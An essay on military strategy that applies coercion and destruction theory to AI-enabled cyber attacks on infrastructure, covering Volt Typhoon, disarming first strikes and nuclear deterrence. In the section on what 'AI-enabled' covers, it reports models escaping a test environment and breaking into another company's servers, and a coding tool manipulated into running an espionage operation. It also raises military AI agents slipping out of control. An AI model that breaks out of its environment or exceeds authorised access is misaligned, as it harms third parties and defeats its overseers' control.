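# Coerced Surrender or Total Destruction: How Strategists Assess a Catastrophic AI-Enabled Attack

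## What separates coercion from destruction

In military strategy, coercion means using harm, or the threat of more harm, to make an opponent choose to comply, while destruction leaves the opponent no choice. Strategists developed this distinction for bombing, blockade and nuclear war. They now apply it to attacks carried out partly or wholly by artificial intelligence, especially cyber attacks on another country's power, water, hospitals and banks.

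Suppose a state shuts off an enemy city's electricity and tells the enemy government that the power will come back tonight if it withdraws from a disputed island. Now suppose another state shuts off the same city's power but sends no message. The city's residents face the same blackout on the first night, but a government that has received the offer knows it can restore the power by withdrawing. Without an offer, it can only repair the grid, retaliate or wait. An attacker that sends no message may still not want to ruin the city. It may only want to blind the government for the three days its troops need to take the island, and have no interest in the power supply after that.

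### Brute force and the power to hurt

Most of the vocabulary comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Brute force takes or holds something by overcoming whoever stands in the way, without needing the victim's cooperation. The power to hurt gains nothing directly. It works only when somebody changes their behaviour to avoid pain, so Schelling counted it as bargaining power. The same act can be either. Schelling wrote that hunting down the Comanches to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, though the losses might have looked much the same.

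Brute force succeeds when it is used, but the power to hurt succeeds best when it is held back, because no concession can undo past damage and the two sides can bargain only over damage still to come. Schelling argued that the victim must know what the attacker wants and believe that complying will spare it, which makes the assurance as important as the threat. Certain death, he remarked, may stun a man but gives him no choice. An attacker who valued the victim's pain above anything the victim could hand over would also have no reason to bargain. Schelling's example of successful coercion is the American capture of Mexico City in 1847, when the United States used little brutality and exchanged an intact capital for everything it wanted from the war.

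Coercion can involve some actual harm, since attackers often inflict a little to make the threat of further harm believable. Schelling read the atomic bombs of August 1945 that way, arguing that the political target at Hiroshima was the survivors in Tokyo.

Karl Mueller, in *The Essence of Coercive Air Power*, a primer he wrote while teaching strategy to US Air Force officers, put the victim's decision into an inequality. Coercion should work when

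Bc − Cc > p(Bs − Cs) + (1 − p)(Bf − Cf)

B stands for benefits and C for costs. The small letters mark complying (c), resisting successfully (s) and resisting but failing (f), and p is the victim's estimate of the chance that resistance succeeds. If the power stays off until the government gives in, the blackout adds its cost to both Cs and Cf and lowers the right-hand side, which is what the attacker wants. If the power stays off whatever the government does, the blackout also adds the same cost to Cc. Both sides then fall by the same amount, so the blackout doesn't affect the comparison, however severe it is.

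Schelling did not think that armies always follow this logic. He described the slaughter when Jerusalem fell to the Crusaders in 1099 as what happens when troops who have suffered a long siege finally get through the walls, and he warned against looking for a shrewd intention behind every atrocity. Soldiers have also never much liked the theory. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, notes that the word "coercion" suggests blackmail to military professionals, and that few officers see killing and dying as just a form of communication. This makes it harder to use Schelling's theory to predict what a military will do. Officers who think of a power grid as a system to break, and not as a hostage, may never plan to offer to stop.

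### Four aims

Punishment hurts a population or an economy to force a concession from its government. The attack ends when the government concedes or the attacker gives up. Mueller describes the mechanism as fear of future pain and points out its weakness. If the victim holds out, the attacker is no closer to its goal, so the victim has reason to doubt any threat that would be a burden for the attacker to carry out.

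Denial tries to make the opponent abandon a military plan by convincing it that the plan will fail. In the inequality, denial lowers p, while punishment raises the costs. The attack ends when the opponent accepts that it cannot win. If the opponent never accepts this, the attacker has still improved its chances of winning outright, as the Allies did against Germany. After studying 40 air campaigns, the political scientist Robert Pape credited denial, not punishment, with successful coercion.

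Paralysis is the temporary loss of a state's ability to govern, communicate and supply itself. Major Fadok, a US Air Force officer who compared theories of paralysis in 1995, defined it as an option meant to disable the enemy rather than destroy it. The idea predates cyber attack by decades. In 1928 Hugh Trenchard, who built up the Royal Air Force, wanted bombers to paralyse the enemy's munitions production and stop all its communications and transport from the outset. The later American theorist John Warden modelled the enemy as five rings with the leadership at the centre, and advised planners to strike the centre first where they could. An attacker seeking paralysis wants to gain time or leave the enemy too confused to continue. The attack can end once the time gained has served its purpose, whether or not the enemy has surrendered.

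Paralysis raises two problems that matter for cyber attack. It is hard to combine with coercion, because a government that cannot communicate or decide also cannot read a demand, agree to it and order its troops home. The line between paralysis and destruction is also disputed. Fadok held that an attacker seeking paralysis differs in intending to keep deaths low, even where some are unavoidable. He also cited another officer, Jason Barlow, who held that the difference depends only on what the technology of the day allows.

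In total destruction, the attacker's goal is to ruin a society, so the victim cannot end the attack by meeting a demand. The attack stops when the attacker runs out of means or targets, or when somebody stops it by force. Mueller uses "destruction" more broadly, for any use of force that is indifferent to the enemy's will. Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor in Iraq was destruction in his sense, since Israel wanted the reactor gone and did not expect to change Iraqi minds, but it was not an attempt to ruin Iraq. A better example of total destruction is the war creed that Schelling attributes to Genghis Khan's early career, which held that the vanquished can never be friends of the victors and so must die. The Khan later kept some captives alive and marched them ahead of his army as the first victims of any resistance.

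States rarely choose total destruction, for reasons Mueller considers obvious. An enemy that capitulates while it can still fight spares the attacker the effort of defeating it completely, and wars in which one side refuses to accept surrender tend to be very expensive. Schelling argued that by August 1945 the United States could probably have exterminated the population of Japan without nuclear weapons, but had no reason to. In his view, nuclear weapons added speed, which made it possible to do such a thing before anyone's fury had cooled.

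Analysts can seldom infer an attack's aim from the damage it does. Mueller notes that a single attack often punishes, denies and destroys at once. Schelling observed that nobody made quite clear whether the naval blockades of both world wars were meant to make the war unendurable for civilians or to starve the armies of supplies, and that nobody needed to, as long as either purpose seemed legitimate. A state that switches off a rival's power grid may have the same mixture of aims, or its ministries may have different ones.

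### What counts as collapse

Total destruction is an aim, while societal collapse is an outcome that an attack can cause without anyone intending it. Collapse here means the lasting loss of functions that keep a population alive and governed, and that the society cannot restore without outside help.

Climate-risk researchers have had to define collapse precisely, and their definitions also apply to AI-enabled attacks. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes it as a steep decline in a society's capacity to provide things like food, housing and security, past a threshold below which basic functions are gone. *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper on worst-case warming, adds political fragmentation or state failure and requires that the losses last. Historians use the word for something slower. *The risk of climate ruin* quotes Joseph Tainter, who says a society has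 collapsed when it rapidly loses an established level of social and political complexity. The paper also notes that civilisations such as Rome and the Maya tended to collapse over decades.

Disaster is a far lower bar than collapse. *What We Measure Matters* reproduces the United Nations definition of a disaster as a serious disruption of the functioning of a community or society at any scale. *A universal severity classification for natural disasters* reports that the EM-DAT disaster database counts an event once it overwhelms local capacity and requires a request for national or international help. A call for outside help therefore cannot by itself mark the line between disaster and collapse. A flooded province that brings in foreign engineers has had a disaster. It would be closer to collapse if its water and food supplies were still failing long afterwards and no working authority remained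 to direct the engineers.

Economic damage is an even worse guide. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, set one of its catastrophic ratings at $20 billion of economic damage a year. An anonymous participant objected that cyber attacks involving AI already do far more damage than that. No country has collapsed from those attacks. In 2024 a faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) cites the episode as an example of how much depends on a few providers. The disruption was costly and global, but it was not close to collapse in any of the senses above.

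### Assured destruction as a yardstick

The far end of the scale has had a numerical benchmark since the 1960s. US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara required that American forces be able to absorb a surprise Soviet attack and still kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. He called this assured destruction, and in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967) he described it as damaging the aggressor until "his society would be simply no longer viable in twentieth-century terms". In a country of 100 million people, the same percentage would be 20 to 25 million dead.

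McNamara's threshold was less scientific than it looks. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), a nuclear policy blog, he began with 25 to 30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry and later lowered both. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* says that he and his staff made "some arbitrary assumptions" because they needed to decide how much nuclear force was necessary. But the threshold had some basis in calculation. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the policy gives his analysts' estimates that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, 15 percent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 percent of industry, while 200 would kill 21 percent and destroy 72 percent. Beyond that, each extra warhead would add much less destruction for its cost.

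McNamara used the number as a ceiling on missile forces when the air force was asking for thousands more missiles than he thought useful. He also used it to tell Moscow that a disarming first strike, meant to remove the victim's ability to retaliate, could not succeed. His *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson on the forces for 1968 to 1972 kept this deterrent purpose separate from "damage limiting", the effort to reduce the harm that an enemy could do to the United States. The best-known measure of a destroyed society therefore comes from a policy of coercion, which would have failed if the United States had had to carry out its threat.

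McNamara's criterion needs care when applied to cyber attacks. Arms Control Wonk notes that his population figure covered deaths from immediate effects. A cyber attack leaves most factories and houses standing and would kill mainly by cutting off necessities such as clean water, heating or insulin, so its toll would depend on how long the outage lasted. A society could also cease to function with far fewer than a fifth of its people dead. Still, the criterion helps show how large a claim it is to compare cyber weapons with nuclear ones. Some experts already make that comparison under the phrase "mutually assured collapse". The Croatian news site tportal reported in *Kako će izgledati i kada će doći do AI 'kibernetičkog nuklearnog rata'* in July 2026 that the idea is that a ruinous cyber attack would damage the attacker as well as the victim.

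### What AI-enabled covers, and why the debate is about cyber attack

"AI-enabled" attacks differ in how much the AI does. In the simplest cases it helps human attackers find flaws and write code faster, and in others it does much of the work itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a case that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which an allegedly state-sponsored group manipulated the company's coding tool into carrying out a large part of an espionage operation by itself. At the extreme, AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, act alone. Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar (2025) use the term "MAICAs" in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* for fully autonomous agents that plan and execute cyber operations for a military.

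Events in 2026 made that extreme less hypothetical. In July, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Whether this counts as AI "going rogue" is contested. The computer scientist Vishal Misra told ETV Bharat that the agents did exactly what their training had taught them, inside very lax security. Drawing on the Washington Post, *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* ("Cyber attacks"), an article on the Greek news site Enikos, describes the incident alongside a robbery in which people used more than 30 AI agents to breach a company in 14 minutes and demand a ransom. People had set the goal in both cases, but the robbers wanted payment and could stop when they got it, whereas OpenAI's researchers had not foreseen or authorised what their models did.

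Coercion depends heavily on whether someone can call the attack off. An offer to restore the power is worthless if the attacker cannot stop its own agents. Schelling raised a similar concern in 1966, when he wrote of nuclear war run by "computerized programs that threaten to take the war out of human hands".

Cyber attack dominates the debate partly because AI can already do an attacker's work in software. It also lets a state hurt the enemy's population without first beating its army, which Schelling thought was what made nuclear weapons new. Unlike a nuclear weapon, it can cause harm that the attacker may be able to reverse, and that kind of harm is well suited to an offer to stop. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (Perkovich and Levite, 2017) called cyber weapons an increasingly important tool of coercion and includes a chapter that compares them to rubber bullets and pepper spray. Michael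 Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official who co-wrote that chapter, was making a much larger claim for cyber weapons by 2026.

Strategists sometimes consider cyber attacks together with other weapons. The survey of 272 experts grouped cyber attack with autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Perkovich and Levite noted that states plan to use cyber tools in large conventional campaigns. Nuclear weapons are also the most likely response to an attack that threatened a nuclear power's survival.

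### Four views

Strategists and AI researchers disagree about where an AI-enabled attack would lead. Some hold that attackers would stop short of destruction, since a ruined country has nothing left to concede and may still be able to hit back. Sceptics of cyber power think cyber attacks are too brief and too easily repaired either to force a surrender or to destroy a country. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, accepts that this has been broadly true so far but argues that AI agents remove the main obstacle, the shortage of expert attackers, and so could make the effects of cyber attacks broad and sustained. Dubber and Lazar are among those who fear that an attack could aim at collapse or cause it unintentionally, for example if a military's own agents slip out of its control.

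## The case that attackers would stop short of destruction

The argument that attackers would stop short of destruction is that they would need something left to threaten. A state that wants a disputed island, a change of policy or an end to a war usually needs the other government to agree, and a government agrees in order to save something. Schelling argued that the two sides can bargain only over damage still to come. An attacker that has destroyed nine-tenths of a country can therefore offer to spare only the remaining tenth, and after a collapse it can offer nothing. An attacker that understood this would do enough damage to make its threat believable, then stop while it could still threaten most of the country.

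An exception is an attacker with several opponents, which might ruin one to frighten the others into making concessions. But the others would have to believe that giving in would spare them, and they might doubt it if the ruined country had been trying to negotiate.

A ruined state, like a paralysed one, would also find it hard to surrender. Even if its government could still accept the terms, its armed forces would have to receive the order to stop fighting and believe it was genuine. An attacker could try to spare the government's communications, but ministries rely on much the same power and telephone companies as everyone else.

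Nuclear powers have planned for the loss of their governments in ways that could deter an attacker from destroying them. In a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani described the "letter of last resort" aboard British missile submarines. A commander who concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed Britain opens the letter, which may contain the prime minister's instruction to fire. Her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, added the example of the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system that would trigger retaliation automatically if it registered the loss of the national command. An attacker who wipes out such a government also removes the people who could have held the missiles back. Both arrangements are meant for nuclear war, and outsiders, including the attacker, can only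 guess how a submarine commander would interpret silence after a cyber attack.

An attacker that destroys a country also loses whatever it valued there. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a United States so far ahead in AI that it could defeat any rival. He suggests that even then, removing China as a power might do the United States more harm than good, because the effort would divert resources from a booming economy, end profitable trade and perhaps leave a few Chinese warheads aimed at American cities. An attacker that wants territory likewise has reason to keep the ports and factories there working. US intelligence agencies judge that Beijing would prefer to absorb Taiwan without force, according to The Washington Times (2026).

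### Volt Typhoon

The best-known preparations for a strategic cyberattack are Chinese, and they fit this reasoning fairly well. In February 2024, US agencies and their allies described Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state, in a joint advisory, the Australian Signals Directorate's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. The group had entered the office networks of several infrastructure operators, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the US mainland and in territories including Guam. The US agencies found that its choice of targets did not match ordinary espionage. They judged with high confidence that it was pre-positioning itself to move from the office networks to the systems that control physical equipment and disrupt them.

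US intelligence agencies wrote in their 2025 threat assessment that Volt Typhoon's access was for attacks "during crisis or conflict", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Their 2026 assessment does not name Volt Typhoon, an omission that the research group BISI criticised in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*. The assessment still ranks China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American infrastructure, according to WaterISAC, which shares security information among US water utilities. The security firm DeepStrike wrote in August 2026 that nobody had confirmed Volt Typhoon's complete removal.

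Analysts usually think China's access to American infrastructure is meant to deter or delay American action over Taiwan. Vish (2026), in *Cyber Redlines and China*, argues that access to systems with no intelligence value can only be useful for harming civilians, and describes China as holding American infrastructure hostage. The access in Guam is more direct evidence of a link to Taiwan, because American forces would operate from bases there in a war over Taiwan.

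Deterring and delaying would require China to use the access in opposite ways. To deter, China would need American leaders to know about the threat in advance and believe that staying out of the war would keep the power on. To delay, the hackers would need to strike by surprise in the first days of a war, when disabling a port or telephone exchange would hold up ships and aircraft. Volt Typhoon's secrecy suits delay better, because a threat can't deter American leaders if they don't know about it. When Western governments exposed the group, they told American leaders that a war over Taiwan might reach American power stations, which gave China some deterrent effect without China having to make a threat. They also told utilities what to look for, and a utility that finds and removes the hackers' access ends the threat to its own systems.

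An attacker trying to delay or deter American intervention over Taiwan would not need to ruin the United States. A few weeks of confusion would be enough to cause delay, and deterrence works only if the country is intact and still has something to lose. An attack severe enough to threaten American survival could also give a hesitant government a strong reason to fight.

China might also use the same access to punish, by shutting off power to American cities in the middle of a war and offering to restore it if the fleet withdrew. It might keep the access in reserve to discourage American attacks on its own grid. The anonymous site Adversary Wire calls the aim "deterrence and escalation management", and adds that the United States and its allies have been developing similar capabilities. Chinese commanders may also have no settled plan, since armed forces like to collect options before their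 leaders decide how to use them. A foothold that allows a short disruption might also allow a long one. Analysts who expect China to stop short of destruction are relying on their view of Chinese interests, which the hackers' behaviour so far can't confirm.

### Fear of retaliation

The threat of retaliation would restrain even an attacker that gained nothing from the victim's survival. The United States has repeatedly declared that it may use force in response to a cyber attack that amounts to an armed attack. Vish believes this threat has mostly prevented the worst attacks. Criminal gangs have temporarily shut down American hospitals, but states have largely refrained from ordering anything similar. She thinks the threat has failed to deter Chinese hackers from lesser attacks, which do harm but don't quite justify war.

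The record is weaker evidence than it looks. China may have held back only because it has not yet fought a war over Taiwan in which to use its access. Vish also describes how quickly a threat can lose its force. In mid-2021 President Biden warned Russia to stop sheltering ransomware gangs. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Washington redirected its penalties toward that war, and by 2023 the gangs were again attacking American infrastructure.

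A threatened response that grows with the damage also gives an attacker a reason to stop at every stage. Breached Company's *Inside China's Cyber War Rehearsals* quotes Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who headed the US Air Force's cyber command, as saying in September 2025 that if China made destructive cyber attacks on American infrastructure during a conflict, "that is total war in my definition". One general's definition isn't government policy, but a threat like this could work against restraint. If China expected the same response to a three-day blackout as to a national collapse, stopping at three days would not reduce the retaliation it faced.

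To retaliate, the victim must also know who attacked. Karl Mueller discusses this problem in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that the American research organisation RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania. He writes about sabotage of AI projects, where an attacker might hope to stay hidden. Hiding would be harder after an attack that broke a whole country's infrastructure during a confrontation than after a small one, because there would be fewer suspects.

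### The "splendid first cyber strike"

An attacker that could prevent retaliation would not face this restraint. Nuclear strategists call a first strike that destroys the enemy's entire arsenal a "splendid first strike". Jim Mitre of RAND adapted the phrase in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work, might be so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyberdefences that it could deliver a "splendid first cyber strike that completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike".

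The AI would look for flaws in the enemy's networks, including those the enemy needs to launch its own cyber attacks. The attacker would then exploit the flaws before the enemy could launch anything. If all went well, the enemy would lose only its cyber weapons. Mitre does not claim that the strike would disable submarines, bombers, missiles or armies, although he says it could upset the military balance in important regions. A disarming strike of this kind also need not touch the enemy's hospitals or water supply, so it would be much narrower than the term's nuclear meaning suggests.

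An attacker that has disabled a government's cyber forces can leave the power on and threaten to cut it, region by region, unless the government withdraws from a disputed island. The government can comply, endure the blackouts, or escalate to missiles over harm that has not yet happened. Mueller pointed out that victims tend to doubt a threat that would be burdensome to carry out. This one is no longer burdensome, at least as long as the victim doesn't escalate. The victim also expects a lower chance of resisting successfully, and in Mueller's inequality both changes favour compliance. The attacker can cut power to one region, wait for an answer, and restore it if the victim agrees.

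Disarming an opponent makes coerced surrender easier and destruction less necessary. Fear of retaliation is one of the better reasons for an attacker to destroy everything at once, and a successful disarming strike removes it. Govind Pimpale, who thinks AI could make nuclear disarming strikes possible, writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a defender without retaliatory forces would be at the aggressor's mercy and "forced to surrender". In his account, the leading state gains leverage and might never have to fire a nuclear weapon to use it.

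This reassurance has two problems. An attacker can safely destroy a disarmed country, so the country would survive only if the attacker wanted something from it. Disarmament also might not last. In the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon notes that a cyber attack would disable a nuclear power's command systems only temporarily, and that the attacker would have to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow the government to remove the weapons for good. Cyber forces can also rebuild. An attacker who expects the victim to recover in a month has a month to extract its concession, and may be tempted to do lasting damage in that time. Surrender terms that include inspections could solve this problem if the victim accepts them in time.

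### Would nuclear forces survive?

For a nuclear-armed victim, most of this matters only if AI can also neutralise its missiles. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider three ways to do that: destroying the weapons, disabling the command systems that would order a launch, and shooting down any missiles that are launched.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the oceans are noisy, and the search covers tens of millions of square miles. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender can respond by simply playing recorded submarine noise through an underwater speaker. An attacker would have to find every boat at once, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Missile launchers on trucks are more exposed because AI is good at picking out vehicles in satellite images. Their owners can use netting,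 tunnels and dummy trucks, none of which requires advanced AI.

Winter-Levy thinks AI could most plausibly help an attacker through a cyberattack on command systems, which could delay an order to retaliate while the attacker hunted for launchers. But these systems are probably among a state's best-defended networks, and the United States has more than 150 separate ones. Intruders who stay inside them for long risk discovery, and the victim could mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also can't rehearse against the real target. Fearon also stresses that thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right the first time, and he doesn't see how even a very advanced AI could reliably calculate the odds. A threatened state can also isolate its command systems more strictly from outside networks, randomise its movements, or hide weapons where no missile defence would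 stop them.

Pimpale replies that the obstacle has always been cost. He expects AI to design and manage most of the engineering of military hardware, cutting its cost about tenfold by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites could then detect the wakes of submarines, underwater drones could follow the submarines, and thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop the missiles that survived a first strike. His example is a $1 million missile and an interceptor whose cost falls from $10 million to $100,000, but that is a hundredfold fall. The tenfold fall he predicts would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile, and Winter-Levy points out that decoys are often much cheaper than the interceptors they draw. Pimpale could answer that interceptors would only need to deal with the few missiles left after a first strike. He doubts that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright,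 though he thinks AI could help to confuse or delay them. Even his case for disarmament therefore depends far more on satellites, drones and very accurate missiles than on a disarming cyberattack.

Strategists disagree about how complete a disarming strike must be. Many academics hold that an attacker who destroys 90 percent of Russia's weapons has gained little, because the remaining weapons would still devastate the attacker's country. US policy has long given weight to limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who shared that view might gamble on an imperfect strike.

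AI could also advance faster than rivals can respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani regard this as the main exception to their argument. A state that suddenly got much better at reading the satellite images it already collects would build nothing a rival could see, so the rival might not know it needed to hide its launchers better. They still expect leaders to hesitate, because launching hundreds of warheads on an untested calculation is an enormous gamble.

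### What a leading state could demand

If nuclear forces survive, a state that leads in AI can still hurt its rivals. The most influential account of what it might do is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper distinguishes two advantages a state could gain from superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. A "strategic monopoly" would give the state power over the whole world. "Subnuclear dominance" would give it overwhelming weapons, such as a cyberweapon able to destroy a rival's critical infrastructure, but leave it exposed to nuclear attack. The paper describes the rival's fate as subject to the leader's will, which suggests that the rival would survive and obey. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which defends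 the paper, concedes that a strategic monopoly would probably require undermining mutual assured destruction, "a high bar".

Fearon doubts that subnuclear dominance would let a state extract much from a nuclear power. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a war between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the stakes. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can prevail against a stronger opponent. North Korea's economy is tiny beside that of the United States, but American pressure has not made the country give up its weapons. AI might create new ways to harm a distant population, but Fearon thinks this would only add to a situation in which the great powers already hold each other's cities hostage.

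Fearon's argument is much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. He accepts that a country leading in AI could gain real battlefield advantages over them. Those without a nuclear ally depend mostly on the attacker wanting a working economy, a market or a compliant neighbour.

Fear of a rival's lead could also drive a state to attack without seeking concessions, which would remove one reason for restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival that races for unilateral dominance, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. Their escalation ladder runs from covert interference and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. A state doing this wants to stop the project, much as Israel wanted to destroy the Osirak reactor, and doesn't need the enemy to sign an agreement or keep functioning afterwards.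 Most of these attacks would leave the rest of the country standing. Delaney's version of the ladder, however, ends with nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the continent, endangering an entire society to stop a few computer projects.

Delaney considers this by far the least likely rung of the escalation ladder, and he is unsure that any escalation would occur. His estimates, which are one analyst's guesses, are a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, 60 percent that it would then act strongly enough to delay the project by six months, and 60 percent that the United States would back down, for a combined chance of about 25 percent. The third figure concerns America's response, so his chance that China attacks is the product of the first two, 42 percent.

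Leaders may also misjudge when to act. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the assumption that great powers would recognise the threshold of superintelligence before a rival crossed it. Miles Brundage, in the RAND collection, warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first on incomplete information if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Mueller thinks such beliefs matter more for stability than what the AI can actually do. So even if Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive, a government that believed otherwise might still attack.

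## The case that cyber attack can neither force surrender nor destroy a country

Some scholars doubt that a cyber attack can ruin a country or frighten its government into giving way. If they are right that it cannot ruin a country, it doesn't matter whether an attacker would choose to stop short of destruction. Most of them wrote between 2009 and 2023, when people did nearly all the work of an attack. They were answering officials such as Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary who warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". In the foreword to a 2013 US Army War College monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, Douglas Lovelace wrote that Gray found the warnings of catastrophe "thoroughly unconvincing".

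### Damage that does not last

In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2013) considered what an attacker would gain from a cyber attack, while most writers had focused on the damage it could do. He argued that force works by conquest or coercion. Cyber attack cannot conquer by itself, and it can coerce only by threatening harm that is both large and lasting. Shutting down a power grid or closing airports could cost enormous sums, but he expected engineers to repair most of the damage quickly and fairly cheaply. If a government expects power to return within days, the attack adds only a few days' losses to the cost of resisting in Mueller's inequality.

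Gartzke tested the Pearl Harbor comparison by imagining that Japanese pilots had dropped "delay bombs", which disabled ships for hours, days or possibly weeks but did no permanent harm. Japan attacked in 1941 to weaken the US Navy for long enough to seize the oil of Southeast Asia and fortify what it had taken. With delay bombs, it would have started a total war against an enemy that would soon be back at full strength, and Gartzke thought its leaders would almost certainly have decided not to attack. A temporary effect is useful only to an attacker that can exploit it with physical force before it wears off. Gartzke concluded that cyber attack mostly helps states that are already strong against weaker ones.

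This allows for one way that analysts expect China to use its access to American infrastructure. If an attack slowed American forces for two weeks, a landing on Taiwan would be the follow-up that Gartzke requires. His argument is stronger against a plan to defeat the United States by cyber attack alone, since no foreign army could occupy the country. *The Folly of Cyber War* is more dismissive, arguing that cyber attack loses all its value as a war grows more intense.

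### Threats that the victim can fix

Gartzke's other objection is that cyber attacks are hard to use as threats. Suppose a foreign power can switch off a country's mobile phones and threatens to do so. The country's leaders will suspect a bluff. The foreign power can prove its claim by showing them how it got in, or by switching the phones off for an hour, but either gives the country's engineers what they need to close the gap. Gartzke called such weapons "use and lose". He contrasted them with the radar-evading aircraft that the United States revealed in the 1990s. Its enemies couldn't do much about the aircraft even when they knew about them, so the United States could freely threaten to use them.

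Secrecy also makes it harder for a victim to surrender. An attacker that hides its identity escapes retaliation, but its victim has nobody to concede to. "How does one surrender to no one in particular?" Gartzke asked. An impostor could also issue demands in the attacker's place.

He assumed that victims act on what they learn, and they don't always. The companies that lost power in Ukraine's 2015 blackout had discovered the intruders months earlier and done nothing. In *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), Martin Libicki, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, also described how an attacker might make a threat without giving away the means to carry it out. The attacker makes the lights flicker in a big city, the government spends heavily and promises that it will never happen again, and then the attacker does it again. Engineers can patch the flaws behind both incidents, but they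 can't remove the attacker's ability to find more. Libicki thought the second flicker would be hard to achieve, because the victim would by then be working to prevent it. The scheme's coercive value depends on how quickly the attacker can find a new way in.

### Why a victim might hold out

Libicki argued that cyberwar cannot disarm an enemy, much less destroy it, and cannot occupy territory without physical combat. He found it almost inconceivable that it could replace a government with a more pliable one. He didn't think it could disarm even the enemy's hackers, who need only cheap computers and a connection and could be anywhere. Jim Mitre's 2025 idea of a "splendid first cyber strike" contradicts Libicki's claim that cyberwar cannot disarm an enemy. Mitre would have to show that an AI could keep the enemy's hackers out of action even though they can quickly replace their equipment.

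Libicki argued that air power tends to succeed at coercion when a society becomes convinced that matters will only get worse. Cyber attack is more likely to convince it of the opposite, because each attack exposes a weakness that the victim then repairs or works around. An attacker that strikes harder and faster also uses up its best openings sooner. Libicki expected the openings to run out because there is "no forced entry in cyberspace". Unlike a bomb, which makes its own hole in a wall, a hacker needs a flaw or mistake that is already there. He allowed a partial exception for attacks that flood a website with traffic, but considered those a minor nuisance to power companies and armies.

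Societies can also endure a great deal. Libicki pointed to the people of Sarajevo, who held out under siege from 1992 to 1995, and to the failure of most trade embargoes to make a country yield. A government under cyber attack can also easily deflect anger. Private companies own most power stations and banks, so ministers can blame them for poor security and keep the policy that the attacker wants changed.

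*Why Cyber War Will Not and Should Not Have Its Grand Strategist* (Libicki, 2014) argues that the damage from cyber attack has an upper limit. Victims reverse the effects of most attacks within hours or days of discovering them. Even if hackers could somehow always control the systems they attacked, people would give up networking, and the economy would go back to where it was in 1995, when the internet began to spread beyond universities and defence sites. Libicki thought this a much smaller setback than bombing on the scale of the Second World War, and noted that cyber attacks had "yet to kill anyone".

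He acknowledged the weak point in this argument, which is that a society that cannot easily go back may suffer more than if it had never adopted networks. When he wrote, 1995 was 19 years in the past, and it is now 31. A bank that has closed its branches and let go everyone who remembers paper ledgers can't go back to working as it did in 1995 within a week, even if it could in a few years.

In *Disruptive by Design*, Major Brian Kerg, a US Marine officer, says military planners would struggle to argue that cyber attack could ever rival strategic bombing. But he warns that in a conventional war an ambitious enemy might launch as many cyber attacks as it could and sustain them, hoping to paralyse the country. Such an enemy would not care that each weapon works only once, because this "use and lose" problem matters much less to a state that means to use everything in the same week than to one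 that wants to threaten for months.

### Speed, intensity and control

Gartzke and Libicki argue mostly from the purposes of war, while Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) examines how a cyber operation works. Maschmeyer compares hackers to spies who work their way into an institution and turn it against its owners. Both depend on staying hidden, because a victim can arrest a spy or delete malicious software once it finds them. Both also work through a system that somebody else designed.

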